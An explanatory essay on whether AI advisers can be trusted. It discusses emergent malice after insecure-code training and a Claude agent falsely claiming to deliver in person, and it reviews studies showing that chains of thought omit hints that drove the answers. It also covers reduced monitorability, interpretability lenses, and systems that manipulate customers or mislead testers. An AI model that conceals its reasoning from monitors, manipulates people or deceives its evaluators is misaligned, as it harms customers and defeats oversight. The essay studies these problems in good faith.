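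The proposal explains some odd results. When researchers train a model to write insecure computer code, it may start expressing a wish to harm people, although the code had nothing to do with that. On this account, the model learns from this training what sort of character the Assistant is, and someone who sneaks flaws into other people's software is probably malicious in other ways too. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the malice doesn't appear, because a character who writes it on request needn't be malicious. Models also sometimes talk as if they had bodies. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver her order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

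The claim about the blazer is strange in a very human way, but it is false. So even if Marks and colleagues are right, a machine that talks about itself like a person doesn't necessarily have the life a person would be describing. They are also unsure how much their account leaves out. In one picture they discuss, the model is a monster that wears the Assistant as a mask for inscrutable reasons of its own. In another, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals itself. If the second picture is right, a customer could get to know the Assistant much as readers get to know a character in a novel, whereas under the first she would get to know only the mask. She might not be able to tell from an ordinary phone call which picture was right.

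Carlsmith's main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that alien motives needn't be dangerous. A program that sorts photographs can mistake a gorilla for a school bus because of changes that wouldn't fool a person, yet such programs are often reliable enough to use. He imagines someone "shmonest", whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, and doubts that this difference would make the person unsafe. Developers are mainly trying to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, which may not require motives exactly like ours. Human motives wouldn't be enough either, since Carlsmith also dislikes the idea of a human with unlimited power over the universe.

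How much the difference between honesty and shmonesty matters depends on how often they lead to different behavior. A shmonest system might never state a falsehood but be willing to let a customer believe one. A customer who only asked it the time could use it for years without a problem, but at a complaints desk the difference would come up every day. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives are harder to predict in untested cases, and that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a system with such motives to turn down power over people.

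### What a warm manner is worth

People can't inspect each other's motives, so they judge honesty by signs such as a warm manner. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer thinks a stranger who offers her advice is as likely to be manipulative as honest, and that 80% of honest people and 40% of manipulative people have a warm manner. Out of 100 such strangers, 40 are honest and warm, and 20 are manipulative and warm. A warm stranger therefore has a 40 in 60, or 67%, chance of being honest, and the customer is right to trust him more than she did before.

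Now suppose the adviser is a machine. A company can give it the same warm manner whether it is set up to help customers or to get rid of them. Suppose that half of 100 machines are honest, and that 80% of the honest ones and 80% of the manipulative ones are warm. Then 40 of the 80 warm machines are honest, so her trust should stay at 50%. The result is the same for any percentage, as long as it is equal for both groups.

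The general rule is

odds of honesty after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if honest ÷ chance of the sign if manipulative).

The fraction is 2 for people in this example but 1 for the machine, so she learns nothing from the sign when the machine shows it. Suppose the adviser also hesitates before bad news and admits to a small mistake, and that all three signs are independent and each is twice as common among honest people. Her odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%, if the adviser is human, but stay even if it is a machine that can produce all three signs at will. So if a customer judges a machine as she would a person, the better it imitates an honest person's manner, the more she will trust it without good reason.

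This kind of mistake can cost her money. Suppose the adviser recommends a settlement that would gain her £10 if the advice is honest and lose her £15 if it isn't. She should accept only if the chance of honesty is above 60%. At 67%, she gains about £1.67 on average, and at 50% she loses £2.50. A customer who reads the machine's warmth as she would a person's accepts a bad deal, even though she has reasoned correctly from a rule that works with people.

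A warm manner might even be a bad sign. If companies train manipulative systems harder for approval, so that 95% of them are warm, compared with 80% of honest systems, warmth should lower her trust to about 46%.

The figures of 80% and 40% probably overstate how well people judge honesty. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which people judged whether someone was lying, usually without special help. The judges were right only 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the truthful statements and 53% of the lies, so if half of all statements were true, a statement they believed had only about a 54% chance of being true. Even when judging other humans, people learn much less about honesty from manner than they think.

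But a human manipulator has to listen for hours and remember what he has told each person. This effort doesn't make his warmth sincere, but it limits him to fooling a few people at once. The company's system can produce patient replies for a thousand customers an hour at almost no extra cost.

In an essay about meeting new kinds of minds, Carlsmith describes Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers until one of them killed him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said that Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the reverse with AIs, which "will be wearing human costumes". Developers train AIs to seem human, and the AIs may have incentives to seem more human than they are. He also expects that a sufficiently superintelligent machine would know people better than they know themselves.

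Nothing like that has happened yet. In the large persuasion experiments, giving models a person's details made them only slightly more convincing. But even with little information about a particular customer, a model can draw on a lot of information about customers in general, including which apologies calm them down. The customer has no comparable information about the model, so its inscrutability makes manipulation easier even if it is no cleverer than she is.

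### Reading what the machine writes to itself

If people can't judge a machine's honesty from its manner, they could try to examine its reasoning instead. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This would be very useful if it accurately recorded why the model answered as it did.

Researchers test this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question. They then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which the researchers picked at random. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

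A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had worked out the answer from the question alone.

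*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A juror may look harder at the alibi because her neighbour doubted it, and then convict because the alibi was false. If she mentions only the alibi, her account is incomplete but not made up. Looking for the hint in the text can also mislead in the other direction, because a model might mention the professor without having been influenced by him. These are good reasons not to read 25% as the share of honest chains. But the objection doesn't help an investigator much if the chain leaves out what she was looking for.

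*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other ways to test chains of thought. Researchers can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after a serious mistake in its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it tried only one type of hint on one set of questions. *Lie to Me* also reports a distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell what the model is doing. A chain can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor, and models from different developers differ sharply in this respect.

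Monitorability is the more useful of the two for an investigator. She doesn't need a complete history of every answer if the reasoning reliably shows when the system is trying to put a customer off. But she can't take monitorability for granted in newer models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

### Reading the mechanism itself

Another approach examines the numbers inside a model instead of the text it writes. A model processes text through many layers of calculation, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each input changes each output. The lens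 measures how activations affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never does.

If the lens works well enough, it could be very useful at the complaints desk. It might show that the concept of a deadline was active while the system was writing its kind sentence, even though the system never mentioned a deadline to the customer. The investigator would then have a reason to check whether the system was stalling.

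Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such concepts the J-space and compare it to a global workspace. This idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for people to report and reason with, while the rest goes on automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, while she is aware of her plan to go shopping. The comparison is about what the two systems do, and a model could have a workspace in this sense without feeling anything.

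The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They locate the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They also exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Outside experts could therefore question the company about its findings. That is more scrutiny than most claims about a company's own model receive, though it isn't the same as an independent team repeating the experiments.

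The comparison with the brain also suggests what the lens could miss. According to Bownds, most of a model's processing stays automatic and outside the workspace. A salesman who has flattered customers for twenty years no longer has to think about it, so someone who could read only his deliberate thoughts might see no sign of flattery. If a model's tendency to discourage complaints works like that, the concepts it is ready to put into words might look innocent. The lens is therefore better at finding some kinds of problems than at showing that a model has none.

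### People are opaque too

One could object that this standard is unfair. Nobody can trace the calculations in a clerk's brain, and his account of his own motives isn't very reliable. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. The shoppers failed a test very similar to the one with the Stanford professor.

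The objection is right that people can trust each other without knowing how the other person's mind works. It also shows that a model can leave out the real cause of its answer without deceiving anyone, as the shoppers did. But people know roughly what frightens and tempts a clerk, because similar things frighten and tempt them. Even the shoppers' mistake is one that most people would make, so a shopkeeper who has never read any psychology can learn to put the expensive stockings on the right. People may lack both kinds of knowledge about a machine that doesn't share their way of life, so understanding how it works matters more.

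Clerks differ from each other, so if one has a hidden dislike of pensioners, somebody may notice that the others treat pensioners better. Nobody can make that comparison if one model answers every call.

### Trusting a good record

People also trust things they don't understand when those things have worked in the past. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that this is common in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. He concluded that for medical AI, careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how the system works.

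This argument is strong where people can count the outcomes. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen calls and finds no manipulation in any of them. By a standard rule of thumb, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of calls, or one in 1,000. This is real evidence, and she got it without looking inside the model. However, a system that handles 1,000 calls an hour could still manipulate a customer nearly every hour.

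The rule also assumes that the next calls will be like the ones she checked. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 that shows how this can go wrong. Researchers had trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One system, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had relied on this pattern to send them home, some would probably have died. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse that they couldn't see.

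The system had a good record, but acting on it would have changed the conditions that made the record good. People discovered this because they could read the rule and knew enough about hospitals to see what was wrong with it. With drugs, doctors are somewhat protected against such surprises, because a molecule of aspirin doesn't change from year to year or behave differently during a trial, whereas a company may replace its model every few months.

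Carlsmith suggests a way to make a model's record stronger evidence. He imagines a copy of a human brain running on a computer. People could get to know the copy very well and then trust it with something important, but it would be foolish to give it, that same day, an untested drug to make it more intelligent. By the same reasoning, a company should give a model new responsibilities only after testing it, and shouldn't change it in between. The company would still have to judge how the model would act in situations it hadn't met, but at least the record would be of the same model. Carlsmith adds that this testing works only if the model isn't trying to mislead the testers, which the record alone can't establish.

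### Explanations that persuade

A machine's explanations can make people trust it when they shouldn't. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. When the AI explained its recommendations, people were more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, a little like a warm manner, though a bad adviser can produce one as easily as a good adviser can.

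Other experiments are more encouraging. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, also in 2021, had 199 people make decisions with an AI's help. Some designs forced people to think, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them least. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check the answer. Their participants solved mazes, and explanations were more useful when the maze was hard and they saved the participants work.

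In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that transparency can itself be manipulative. On his view, manipulators care only whether their influence works, not whether it reveals reasons to the people they are influencing. Suppose the company writes ten accurate explanations of a disputed bill, tries them on customers and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. It has hidden nothing about how it worked out the bill. On Klenk's view this is still manipulation, because the company chose the explanation without asking whether it would help a customer see if the bill was wrong.

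His view also avoids some of the trouble with inscrutable motives. The investigator can ask what the company, or the training, selected the explanations for, without having to find out whether the model meant to manipulate anyone. The company's own records may show what they were selected for, even if nobody can interpret the model.

An explanation that the customer can check is worth more to her than one that merely satisfies her. If the system sends her the reading behind her bill, she can compare it with the meter, whether the system is honest, deceptive or hostile. But if it assures her that it will never cut off her mother's ventilator, she has nothing yet to check that against.
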